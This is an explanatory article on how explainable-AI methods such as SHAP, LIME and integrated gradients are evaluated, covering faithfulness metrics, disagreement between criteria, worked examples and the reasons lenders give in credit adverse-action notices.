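# How to judge the criteria used to evaluate and optimise explainable AI methods

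## What explanation methods produce and what evaluating them involves

Explainable AI (XAI) is the branch of machine-learning research that studies how to report why a model gave a particular output. A modern neural network computes its output from millions of learned parameters, and nobody can tell why it gave that output just by reading them. An explanation method is an algorithm that takes such a model, usually together with one input, and returns an account of the output, such as a heatmap over an image, a score for each word, or a short list of decisive phrases. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, and two methods often give different accounts of the same output. Anyone who wants to rely on one has to evaluate it first, which is harder than evaluating the model.

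### One sentence and one prediction

Take the film review "Great movie for a great nap!" Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022), in *ferret*, which introduces a software library of the same name for comparing explanation methods, gave this sentence to a language model fine-tuned to sort text into negative, neutral and positive. The model put a probability of 0.92 on positive and 0.01 on negative. Most readers would take the remark as an insult to the film, so the model is wrong. (The paper's running text has the two classes the other way round, but the printed probabilities are clear.)

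A feature attribution gives an importance score to every input feature, such as a word, a pixel or a column of a table. In one example, a variant of the SHAP method scored each word's contribution to the positive class, giving 0.35 to each "great", 0.12 to "movie", 0.00 to "nap" and about 0.05 to each remaining token. Taken at face value, these scores mean that the prediction depended mostly on "great" and not at all on "nap". Attanasio and colleagues interpret them this way and conclude that the model relies on "great" regardless of context.

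A rationale marks a subset of the features as important and gives no scores. Keeping the two highest-scoring words turns the attribution above into the rationale "Great … great". For an image classifier, the attribution would be a heatmap and the rationale would be a region cut out of the image.

### How the common methods compute their scores

**Gradient saliency.** *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) scores each pixel by the size of the derivative of the class score with respect to that pixel. A large derivative means that a small change to the pixel would change the class score a lot. One backward pass through the network produces the saliency map for the whole image.

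**Integrated gradients.** A derivative describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input, and the function may be flat there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-variable example: a function that rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so gradient saliency gives the only variable no credit for a change it plainly caused. Their remedy is to choose a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of the features (a black image, for instance), and to add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

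$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example this gives 2 × ½ = 1, the full change. In general the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness.

**Occlusion.** Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across an image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. A region is important if covering it lowers that probability. When the square covered the face of a Pomeranian pictured with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply and the network's top prediction became "tennis ball".

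*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces **LIME**, which runs the model on many copies of the input with random words deleted or random patches greyed out. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the scores.

**SHAP.** Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrow the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Add the features one at a time in a random order and note how much the model's expected output changes when feature i arrives; the score is the average change over all orders. With N the set of d features and v(S) the expected output when only the features in S are known, that is

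$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The sum runs over every subset of the other features, so the computation doubles with each added feature. Practical versions use a sample of subsets. One of them, Kernel SHAP, is a LIME-style regression with weights chosen so that the solution equals the Shapley values when every subset is included.

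Attanasio and colleagues ran four of the five on the nap sentence. Their library has two versions of integrated gradients, and the last column shows the one that multiplies by the input, as in the published formula.

| Token | SHAP | LIME | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Integrated gradients × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great | 0.35 | −0.07 | 0.12 | −0.08 | −0.09 |
| movie | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.17 | 0.10 | −0.15 |
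| for | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.17 |
| a | 0.06 | −0.01 | 0.04 | −0.06 | −0.15 |
| great | 0.35 | −0.24 | 0.14 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| nap | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.03 | −0.24 |
| ! | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | −0.03 | −0.10 |

Under SHAP, the second "great" is tied as the strongest evidence for the positive verdict, but under LIME it is the strongest evidence against it. A two-word rationale built from the LIME column would be "nap" and "!".

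### Why an explanation has no label

A person can easily check the prediction by reading the sentence, labelling it "negative" and comparing the two labels. Checking the explanation the same way would require a record of how much each word mattered inside the network, which no annotator has. In *Unifying VXAI*, a systematic review of evaluation metrics, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) count this lack of ground truth (a known correct explanation to check others against) among the field's central difficulties. Supplying it would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which is what the explanation was supposed to provide.

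People can mark the words they find decisive in a sentence, and here many would mark "nap", but their marks don't show which words the model used. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of text datasets with human-marked rationales, calls a rationale plausible if people agree with it and faithful if the model actually relied on it. If the classifier did ignore "nap", SHAP's zero is correct and the human mark is wrong as a description of the model.

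An odd-looking explanation does not show that the explanation method failed. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation for one post rested on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. The fault lay in the data, where "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class. These figures make the explanation believable, but they show only that the classifier could have used the word as a shortcut. Most evaluations have no such independent evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they turned to axioms because they could think of no empirical test that would distinguish between a faulty model, a faulty attribution method and artefacts of altering the input.

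Even full knowledge of the model would not settle which explanation is correct. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at the point (1, 3), with (0, 0) as the baseline, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller value along the whole path. The Shapley value splits the credit equally because neither variable raises the minimum until the other is present. Sundararajan and colleagues, who present this example, call a preference between the two answers somewhat subjective. The choice of baseline also changes the answer. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) takes the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), for which integrated gradients returns (½, ½) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0). All of these calculations are correct, but each is for a different question about the same function, so there is no single correct explanation until someone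 specifies the question.

### Properties, metrics and the quality of a metric

Without labels, evaluators rely on properties, which are qualities that a good explanation should have. The most studied property is faithfulness (some papers call it fidelity), which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour. A metric is a computable score meant to measure a property. A criterion is a metric or test together with a rule for using it, such as "recommend the method with the best score".

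One property can have many metrics. The ferret library has three for faithfulness. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence falls when the selected words are deleted, and higher is better. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only those words are kept, and lower is better. The third metric compares the method's ranking of the words with the ranking obtained by deleting each word on its own. On the nap sentence, SHAP scored 0.41, 0.09 and 0.43, and LIME scored 0.01, 0.53 and −0.33. All three metrics are proxies, measurable quantities used in place of the one people care about. They can also rank methods differently, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) concludes that choosing among such metrics is not a neutral measurement decision.

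A metric is reliable if it gives consistent results under consistent conditions, and valid if it measures the property it is said to measure. For example, an evaluator might draw boxes around the objects in photographs and compute the share of attribution that falls inside each box. This metric is reliable in the sense that repeating the calculation on the same heatmap always gives the same number. Its validity as a measure of faithfulness is doubtful, because a network may also use an object's surroundings. Sundararajan and colleagues mention a photograph of a cabbage butterfly for which their method also highlighted the leaf. If the network used the leaf, a faithful map would score lower for showing it. A deletion test that fills the gaps with random values and ranks the methods differently on each run is unreliable, and its results can't be trusted until the evaluator has averaged out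 the noise. Repeating an experiment can establish reliability, but establishing validity requires outside evidence about what the right score would have been.

Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Bridging the Gap in XAI*, a position paper on metrics and regulation, sort most existing metrics into six families:

- Faithfulness: does the explanation reflect what the model actually did?
- Robustness: does the explanation stay much the same under small changes to the input?
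- Localisation: does the importance fall on the region or features known or believed to matter, such as the object in a photograph?
- Complexity: is the explanation short and simple enough to use?
- Randomisation: does the explanation change, as it should, when one replaces the model's learned parameters with random ones?
- Axioms: does the method satisfy stated mathematical requirements, such as completeness?

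The wording for randomisation here differs from that of Seth and Sankarapu, who describe the family partly as stability under small perturbations. That stability is robustness, which requires explanations to stay similar. Randomisation tests instead check that an explanation changes when the model loses everything it learned, because an explanation that looks the same afterwards cannot be describing what the model learned.

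### Three levels of evaluation

A computer calculates all of these scores, but whether an explanation helps anyone is a separate question. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) provides the usual way of organising evaluation methods, with three levels that differ in who takes part and how realistic the task is.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. It measures a formally defined proxy for explanation quality, such as comprehensiveness or the depth of a decision tree. It is cheap and repeatable. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider it most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the type of model or measure in question, but much of the literature skips this validation. They also allow it for immature methods and for cases where human experiments would be unethical.

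In human-grounded evaluation, people who need not be experts do a simplified task. The experimenter might show them two explanations and ask which is better, or show them an explanation and an input and ask what the model will output. The experimenter might also ask what would have to change in the input for the model to give a different answer. For the sentiment classifier, one could show volunteers the SHAP scores and ask them to predict how the model will classify "Great sofa for a great nap!". They have to predict the model's answer even if it is wrong, so the task tests their understanding of the model rather than the sentence.

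In application-grounded evaluation, domain experts perform the real task or a shortened version of it. For example, doctors might make diagnoses with and without the explanations. Evaluators measure the quality of the work, such as errors caught or discrimination avoided. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that explanations written by humans are an important comparison. This type of evaluation provides the most direct evidence but is the most expensive, and human studies of any kind are scarce.

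The levels are supposed to support one another, with results on real tasks showing which simple tasks and formal proxies can be trusted. In 2017 Doshi-Velez and Kim listed the question of which proxies suit which applications as an open problem. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, still found inconsistent and contradictory results across the literature, including realistic trials whose outcomes differed sharply from those of simplified ones. A good score in a simplified evaluation is therefore weak evidence of how a method will perform in a realistic one, unless somebody has tested the link between them.

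### The number of metrics and the decisions that rest on them

Metrics that need no human subjects have multiplied. Dembinsky and colleagues, whose review of these metrics first appeared as a preprint in June 2025, screened 866 papers in full and kept the 362 that proposed an original metric or a variant of one. These papers contained more than 400 metrics, which the review merges into 41 groups. Eighteen of the groups address fidelity directly and three more do so in part. The largest group, with 119 papers, compares explanations with datasets that include annotated or constructed answers, while eight groups rest on a single paper each. Twenty-five groups apply to feature attributions, but only two have a record of use on explanations written in natural language. The counts show how often researchers proposed a metric, not how often anyone used it. Still, the existence of 18 groups of metrics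 for fidelity shows that researchers have not agreed on how to measure it.

This worry matters in practice because the scores often decide whether a method gets published, recommended or allowed in use. A criterion whose result decides any of these is a gatekeeping criterion.

Most explanation methods first face outside scrutiny in peer review. Dembinsky and colleagues observe that authors usually introduce a metric alongside a new explanation method and seldom in a paper of its own. Reviewers may therefore be judging a new method by a metric that the same people proposed and no one else has checked yet.

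Benchmarks turn scores into public rankings. DeYoung and colleagues asked readers to treat the ERASER leaderboard as a "results board", did not prioritise any metric, and released the test sets openly, partly because they did not consider it settled which metrics were correct. Later users of a benchmark can easily use the ranking without these caveats.

Software makes the choice less visible. Attanasio and colleagues present the ferret library as a way to select the most faithful and plausible explanations. In their demonstrations, they name SHAP the best explainer for the nap sentence and the most faithful on a sample of ten hate-speech posts. A practitioner who follows the same routine and adopts the recommended method also adopts the library's metrics and its way of deleting words.

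Evaluation matters even more in audits, where a passing score could count as evidence of compliance. Seth and Sankarapu read Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act as requiring high-risk systems to be transparent and interpretable, and argue that regulators lack standard metrics for checking this. They also warn that a developer can adjust a metric's settings until the preferred method scores well. Even without such adjustments, an auditor would have trouble deciding which scores should pass, because few of the metrics that Dembinsky and colleagues collected come with a clear threshold for a good explanation.

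## Stating what an explanation claims and choosing a criterion for it

Before checking an explanation against the model, an evaluator has to write down what the explanation claims. For the film review, "the model relied on 'great'" could mean that the positive verdict would weaken without the two words, that the two words alone would produce it, or that their scores of 0.35 predict how far the probability would move if someone deleted them. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, so each needs its own test.

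In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, an opinion paper on evaluation, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) treat a heatmap as a claim about which parts of the input mattered more to the decision. Evaluators can then test whether the claim holds. This is difficult because a heatmap or a highlighted phrase does not come with its claim written out.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Two of the readings above match the metrics that DeYoung and colleagues built into the ERASER benchmark. Write m(x)ⱼ for the probability that model m gives to class j, the class it predicted for the full input x, and r for the rationale. Then

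$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j \qquad\qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

where x∖r is the input without the rationale and m(r) is the model's output on the rationale alone. The class stays fixed throughout, even if the model would predict a different one for the shortened text. A negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident after losing the words that supposedly drove its verdict.

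Both formulas need a set of words, so a method that scores words needs a cut-off. DeYoung and colleagues take the k highest-scoring words, with k equal to the average length of the human-marked rationales in the dataset. They also average the result over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens, which makes it depend less on one value of k.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model is 0.90 confident in its verdict and that two methods offer different rationales for it.

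| Rationale | Confidence with the rationale alone | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Confidence without the rationale | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

A is better on sufficiency and B is better on comprehensiveness, and both measurements are correct. A might be one of several enthusiastic phrases in a long review, so it is enough to produce the verdict alone, but so is the rest of the text. B might consist of words that only work together with their neighbours, so the verdict depends on them but the model cannot reach 0.90 from them alone. A is the better explanation if the claim is "these words are enough for the verdict", and B is better if the claim is "the verdict depends on these words".

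Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, call two criteria rank-non-equivalent if there is some model, input and pair of explanations that they put in opposite orders. One such case is enough, so the term doesn't indicate how often reversals happen. On five of the seven datasets in the ERASER benchmark, gradient scores beat attention weights (the weights a model's attention layer puts on each word) on comprehensiveness but lost to them on sufficiency. The sufficiency gaps were small, between 0.009 and 0.015. LIME beat both methods on both metrics on six of the seven datasets. In this benchmark, then, the choice of metric usually determined whether gradient scores or attention weights ranked higher, but it seldom changed which method came first.

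### Infidelity

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency ignore the sizes of the scores once the cut-off has turned them into a set. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a metric that uses the sizes. It treats the attribution as a forecast: change the input by some amount, and the scores should predict how much the output changes. With φ for the vector of scores, f for the model's output and I for the amount subtracted from the input,

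$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi - [\,f(x) - f(x-I)\,]\big)^2\Big]$$

I⊤φ is the predicted change, and the term in square brackets is the actual change. The metric is the average squared difference between them over many perturbations I, so lower values are better.

The evaluator chooses the perturbations. Yeh and colleagues list several options, including replacing the whole input with a baseline, replacing only a subset of features, using a baseline with added noise, and blanking out square patches of an image. In the earlier example of the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), with zero as the baseline, this choice can change which explanation rates better, the scores (½, ½) or the scores (1, 1).

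| Scores | Infidelity when both features go to zero together | Infidelity when one feature at a time goes to zero |
|---|---|---|
| (½, ½) | 0 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Removing both features lowers the output by 1. The attribution (½, ½) adds up to exactly this drop, while (1, 1) adds up to 2. Removing either feature alone also lowers the output by 1, which is the value (1, 1) gives each feature.

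Yeh and colleagues prove more general results of this kind. If the perturbations are tiny steps in one feature at a time, the explanation with the lowest infidelity approaches the plain gradient. If they set one feature at a time to zero, the lowest-infidelity explanation multiplied by the input gives the single-feature occlusion scores. If they set random subsets of features to zero, drawn from a particular distribution, the same product gives the Shapley values. The choice of perturbations therefore largely determines which method scores best, so an infidelity score means little unless the evaluator also reports the perturbations.

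The multiplication also matters because methods report different quantities. Some report the effect per unit of change in a feature, as a gradient does, while others report the feature's total contribution, as integrated gradients does in its published formula. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing the two types separately. Applying the formula above to both without converting them would penalise one type for its units.

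Shanklin and colleagues construct a small example in which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each rank a different explanation best. The model has four on/off features and gives a score of 20 when all are on. Switching off one feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Infidelity uses these four single-feature changes, while sufficiency and comprehensiveness use each explanation's top two features.

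| Scores for features 1–4 | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

The explanation that perfectly predicts the effect of every single-feature change ranks last on both of the other metrics. This happens even with an ordinary model, in which switching a feature on never lowers the score. Single-feature changes contain very little information about how pairs of features affect the score.

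### Three choices inside a criterion

To locate such differences, Shanklin and colleagues write each criterion in a common form with three parts:

$$\mathrm{Faith}(e; x, s) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\,[\,\ell(\omega; s)\,]$$

Here e is the explanation, x the input and s the model's score for the output under explanation.

1. The comparisons, ν. Each draw ω fixes another input x′ to set beside the original. For infidelity, the evaluator draws a perturbation I and compares x with x − I.
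2. The assessment, ℓ. This rule turns the model's scores on the two inputs into a mark for the explanation. For infidelity, the mark is the squared forecasting error with a minus sign, so that higher is better.
3. The aggregation, 𝒜. This rule combines the marks into one number. For infidelity, it is the mean.

A few conditions keep the parts separate. The evaluator may not choose comparisons based on how the model responds to them, the assessment may use no information about the model except its scores on the two inputs, and the explanation must affect the comparisons or the assessment. The rewritten criterion must also rank all explanations exactly as the original did. Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria this way. The table lists five of them and states the claim each one tests.

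| Claim | Criterion | Comparison inputs | Favourable response | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scores predict how much the output changes | Infidelity | The input after a random perturbation | The actual change is close to the forecast | Mean |
| Groups of features with higher total scores have larger effects | Faithfulness correlation | The input with random subsets of a fixed size at baseline values | Larger falls go with larger total scores | Correlation |
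| The prediction depends on these features | Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | The score falls | One comparison |
| These features are enough | Sufficiency | The rationale alone | The score stays high | One comparison |
| The other features hardly matter | Prediction gap on unimportant features | The input with noise in the low-ranked features | The score barely moves in either direction | Mean |

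An evaluator can use the table by first finding the row whose claim matches the intended use, then checking that the comparisons and the favourable response make sense for that claim. Small differences in the assessment can matter. For example, a rationale may include a word that was evidence against the verdict, so that deleting it makes the model more confident. This lowers the explanation's score on comprehensiveness, but raises it on a related criterion, the prediction gap on important features, which uses the absolute size of the change. Which criterion is appropriate depends on whether the explanation claims to list the words that supported the verdict or the words that affected it.

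The form covers only feature attributions and rationales, and only criteria that leave the model unchanged, so it excludes tests that retrain the model after removing features.

### Whether disagreement shows that the metrics are faulty

Metrics can disagree for at least three reasons. People may hold rival concepts of faithfulness, as they do of fairness. They may agree on the concept but fill in its details differently for different uses. Or they may agree on the exact quantity but measure it with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement between the criteria they study comes from filling in the details differently. These criteria all use the model's scores to evaluate an explanation, so they share a standard of accuracy. Each rewritten criterion also reproduces the original ranking exactly, so the differences are in the quantities being measured rather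 than in how well they were estimated.

They also argue, independently of the rewriting, that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and that only a definite claim can be accurate or inaccurate. A rationale or a list of scores does not by itself specify what it claims. Requiring an explanation to be faithful is therefore incomplete until its intended use determines what it claims, and looking for the one correct metric is a mistake.

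Other researchers take disagreement as a sign that the metrics don't work. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) tested fidelity metrics on decision trees, where the correct explanation can be read directly from the model. After two experiments on datasets with 52,000 images, they judged current fidelity metrics too unreliable for real use. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019) borrows reliability statistics from psychological testing, treating each image as a rater and each explanation method as a test. One statistic measures whether different images produce the same ranking of methods, and another measures whether different metrics agree about the same method.

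*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) starts from the same disagreement and tries to find which metric to trust. It defines a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that the metric rates explanation u as more faithful than explanation v, given that u really is more faithful. Since the true order is unknown, the experiments compare the output of explanation methods with random explanations and assume that the random ones are less faithful. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) reports that sufficiency and comprehensiveness came out as the most diagnostic metrics. This does not settle which of the two to use, because both can distinguish non-random explanations from random ones and still rank two non-random explanations differently, as they do with rationales A and B.

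Both positions seem partly right, but they apply to different failures. Better measurement would not remove the reversal between A and B, because all four confidences are exact. Low agreement between metrics is therefore expected if they test different claims. But if a metric gives a low score to an explanation known to be correct for the claim it tests, stating the claim more carefully won't help. Nor will it fix distortions from out-of-distribution inputs, which deletion easily creates, or stop methods from raising their scores without explaining anything better. Shanklin and colleagues accept this division between how reliably a metric measures its target and whether that target is the right one. They leave open which of these two questions the choice of replacement values for deleted features belongs to.

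Free-text explanations raise the same problem, although they lie outside the framework. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) applied two pass/fail faithfulness metrics to explanations that four language models wrote for ECQA, a set of commonsense questions. The metrics disagreed on 36% of the samples for one model and on 51% to 54% for the other three. In about two thirds of the disagreements, the same metric failed the explanation, so that metric is probably stricter.

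The case for a shared concept is weaker than it looks, because Shanklin and colleagues admit only criteria that use the model's scores, which partly explains why they find agreement on a standard of accuracy. They limit their conclusion to the kinds of evaluation they examined. Somebody who wants to know about the model's internal computation has a rival concept, and no choice of comparison inputs would satisfy them. In their opinion paper, Jacovi and Goldberg define a faithful explanation as one that accurately represents the model's reasoning process. They point out that many tests rely on the implicit assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way, but two models could give identical outputs by different internal routes.

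Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, had already called the requirement of faithfulness vague and incomplete. Their example is a model with a selector that picks out words and a predictor that sees only those words. Researchers usually call the selected words a faithful explanation, because nothing else reached the predictor. But the selector may already have made the decision and passed it on through the positions of the words, for instance by selecting the start of the text for one class and the end for another. To test whether this was possible, Jacovi and Goldberg trained a classifier to recover the model's decision from the positions alone. For one such model on IMDB film reviews, it succeeded 69% of the time, against 50% by chance. For the same model on a dataset of clinical-trial reports, it did barely better than chance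 (33.5% against 33.3%). They note that success shows only that the predictor could have used the positions, not that it did.

Jacovi and Goldberg's remedy is to start from what readers take a highlight to mean. Readers may see it as a summary, which the model selected before deciding and which contains everything that informed the decision, or as evidence the model selected afterwards to support a decision it had already made. The two-part model guarantees neither. They propose letting the model predict from the full text, then selecting words, then checking that the model makes the same prediction from those words alone. This guarantees that the words are supporting evidence, but not that they are all the evidence. The check is a pass/fail form of sufficiency, which suits a claim about supporting evidence.

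Shanklin and colleagues agree that what an explanation claims should be established first. Besides readers' expectations, they consider the explanation's form, the rules that govern it and the purposes it serves. In their test case, the law already addresses all three.

### The reasons a lender gives for refusing credit

A US lender that refuses credit, or worsens the terms of existing credit, must tell the applicant the principal reasons. The document is called an adverse action notice, and the duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator, publishes an official interpretation of the rule, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*. For lenders that use a credit scoring system, it contains these requirements:

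- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored.
- The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see its connection with creditworthiness.
- The notice need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help the applicant.

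The interpretation allows more than one method for selecting the reasons. A lender may name the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of applicants who narrowly passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar to those of either of these.

On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew a 2022 circular on notices for decisions by complex algorithms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the agency also stopped using disparate-impact analysis, a statistical method for finding unintended discrimination, under the same Act. Shanklin and colleagues find that neither change affected the duty to send notices or the official interpretation.

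Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a procedure for finding the reasons when the scoring model is a complex one. They worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve.
2. Put strongly correlated fields into groups, such as all measures of late payment.
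3. Compute each group's Shapley value for the log-odds of default, switching groups from the reference profile's values to the applicant's. The name of this variant is Baseline Shapley, or B-Shap.
4. Name the groups with the largest values.

Nair and colleagues tried it on simulated records of 50,000 customers with ten fields. The model declined anyone whose predicted probability of default exceeded 25%. The reference profile used the 75th percentile of each field and had a predicted probability of 1.6%. For an applicant with a predicted probability of 29.4%, credit age accounted for 59.4% of the difference in log-odds from the reference profile and recent credit inquiries for 36.2%, so these would be the two reasons given for declining the application.

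Grouping can change the reasons listed in a notice. For a second applicant, at 85.8%, the two largest contributions without grouping both came from late-payment fields (31.3% and 28.9%), ahead of credit age (26.5%), so a two-reason notice would have listed late payment twice. With grouping, late payment accounted for 75.7% and credit age for 30.2%, with small negative contributions from other groups, so the notice would list late payment and credit age.

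Shanklin and colleagues rewrite the selection step in their three-part form and ask what supports each choice. They find good grounds for tying the reference profile to the standard for approval, which favours a profile close to the decision boundary. A notice explains why the lender refused an application instead of approving it, the regulator's first example method uses applicants at or just above the passing score, and the notice is partly meant to show applicants where they fell short.

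The bank's procedure allows such a profile, but its illustration uses a much safer one. In log-odds, the first applicant was about 0.22 above the approval threshold and 3.24 from the reference profile. The applicant therefore needed to close only about 7% of the difference that the procedure divided up. Nair and colleagues consider using the nearest point on the boundary, but object that the boundary is itself an estimate and that a reference that varies between applicants may be hard to explain to customers. The legal support is also mixed, since the regulator's second example compares the applicant with all applicants, including those who failed.

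How to treat factors that act together remains an open question. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high utilisation (the share of available credit in use) raise the log-odds by 4, but only in combination. Late payments add 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each independently. B-Shap splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice that lists two reasons names late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting the utilisation figure alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either named factor. If that figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

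Applying the earlier definitions to the same example, in log-odds instead of probabilities, shows how much depends on the criterion.

| Two reasons in the notice | Mean B-Shap contribution | Mean fall from correcting each factor alone | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 2.75 | 2.75 | 5.5 | 4 |
| Credit history, utilisation | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5.5 |
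| Utilisation, late payments | 2.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 6.5 |

Each of the three notices is best in at least one column. (Credit history with late payments would tie with the last row.) Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone does not work in general, as Shanklin and colleagues show with the opposite case. If either of two bad factors is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this rule would give neither factor any credit.

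The regulation does not settle which criterion to use. Its example methods compare the applicant's score on each factor with an average. This works for a traditional scorecard, which adds up separate points for each factor, but not when two factors act only in combination, because neither has a score of its own. B-Shap divides the joint effect to avoid counting it twice, but this supports the notice only if "principal reasons" means the factors with the largest shares of the difference. The notice is also meant to help applicants find errors and improve their position, which suggests naming factors whose correction would change the outcome. Shanklin and colleagues do not choose between these two meanings, and they leave the assessment and aggregation rules in the bank's procedure for later work.

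*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a related procedure that averages over several approved applicants. The contributions add up exactly to the difference in scores, but this does not show that the lender chose suitable references. It also does not show which field to name within a group. A large contribution from revolving credit could reflect high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit, and the applicant would need to respond differently to each.

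## Deciding whether the explanation should describe the model or the data

All the faithfulness criteria above compare an explanation with the model's own output. They do not test whether a highlighted feature is related to the outcome being predicted, although many readers will assume that it is. A radiologist who learns that a cancer prediction rested on a certain patch of tissue will probably take the patch for a sign of cancer. This assumption can be wrong even when the model is excellent and the explanation describes it correctly.

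### Features that cancel noise

Suppose one sensor records a signal plus a disturbance, x₁ = s + d, and a second sensor records only the disturbance, x₂ = d. The second reading alone doesn't help estimate the signal, but subtracting it from the first gives the signal exactly. A feature like x₂, which has no statistical association with the target but improves a model's predictions, is called a suppressor variable. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses this example to show the problem with treating weights as measures of importance. The perfect model has weights 1 and −1, which makes the two sensors look equally informative.

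Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, a position paper, argue from a noisier version that they call Example A. The target Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the features are

$$X_1 = Y + H_1, \qquad X_2 = H_2$$

where H₁ and H₂ are normally distributed noise with standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and correlation c. X₂ is independent of Y. The best linear model nevertheless gives it a weight whenever the two noises are correlated:

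$$w_1 = \alpha, \qquad w_2 = -\alpha\,\frac{c\,s_1}{s_2}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(c\,s_1/s_2)^2}}$$

The factor α only scales the weight vector to length 1. With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, c·s₁/s₂ is 1.012 and α is 0.703, so the weights are 0.703 and −0.711. The irrelevant feature, X₂, gets the slightly larger weight in absolute value. Giving it a weight is justified because the model classifies about 97% of cases correctly with both features, compared with 87% with X₁ alone and 50% with X₂ alone.

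If Y is +1 and the noise values are −1.2 and −1.0, then x₁ is −0.2, which points to the wrong class. But x₂ is −1.0, which suggests that noise pushed x₁ down. The model's score is 0.703 × (−0.2) + (−0.711) × (−1.0) = 0.57, which is positive, so the model classifies the case correctly.

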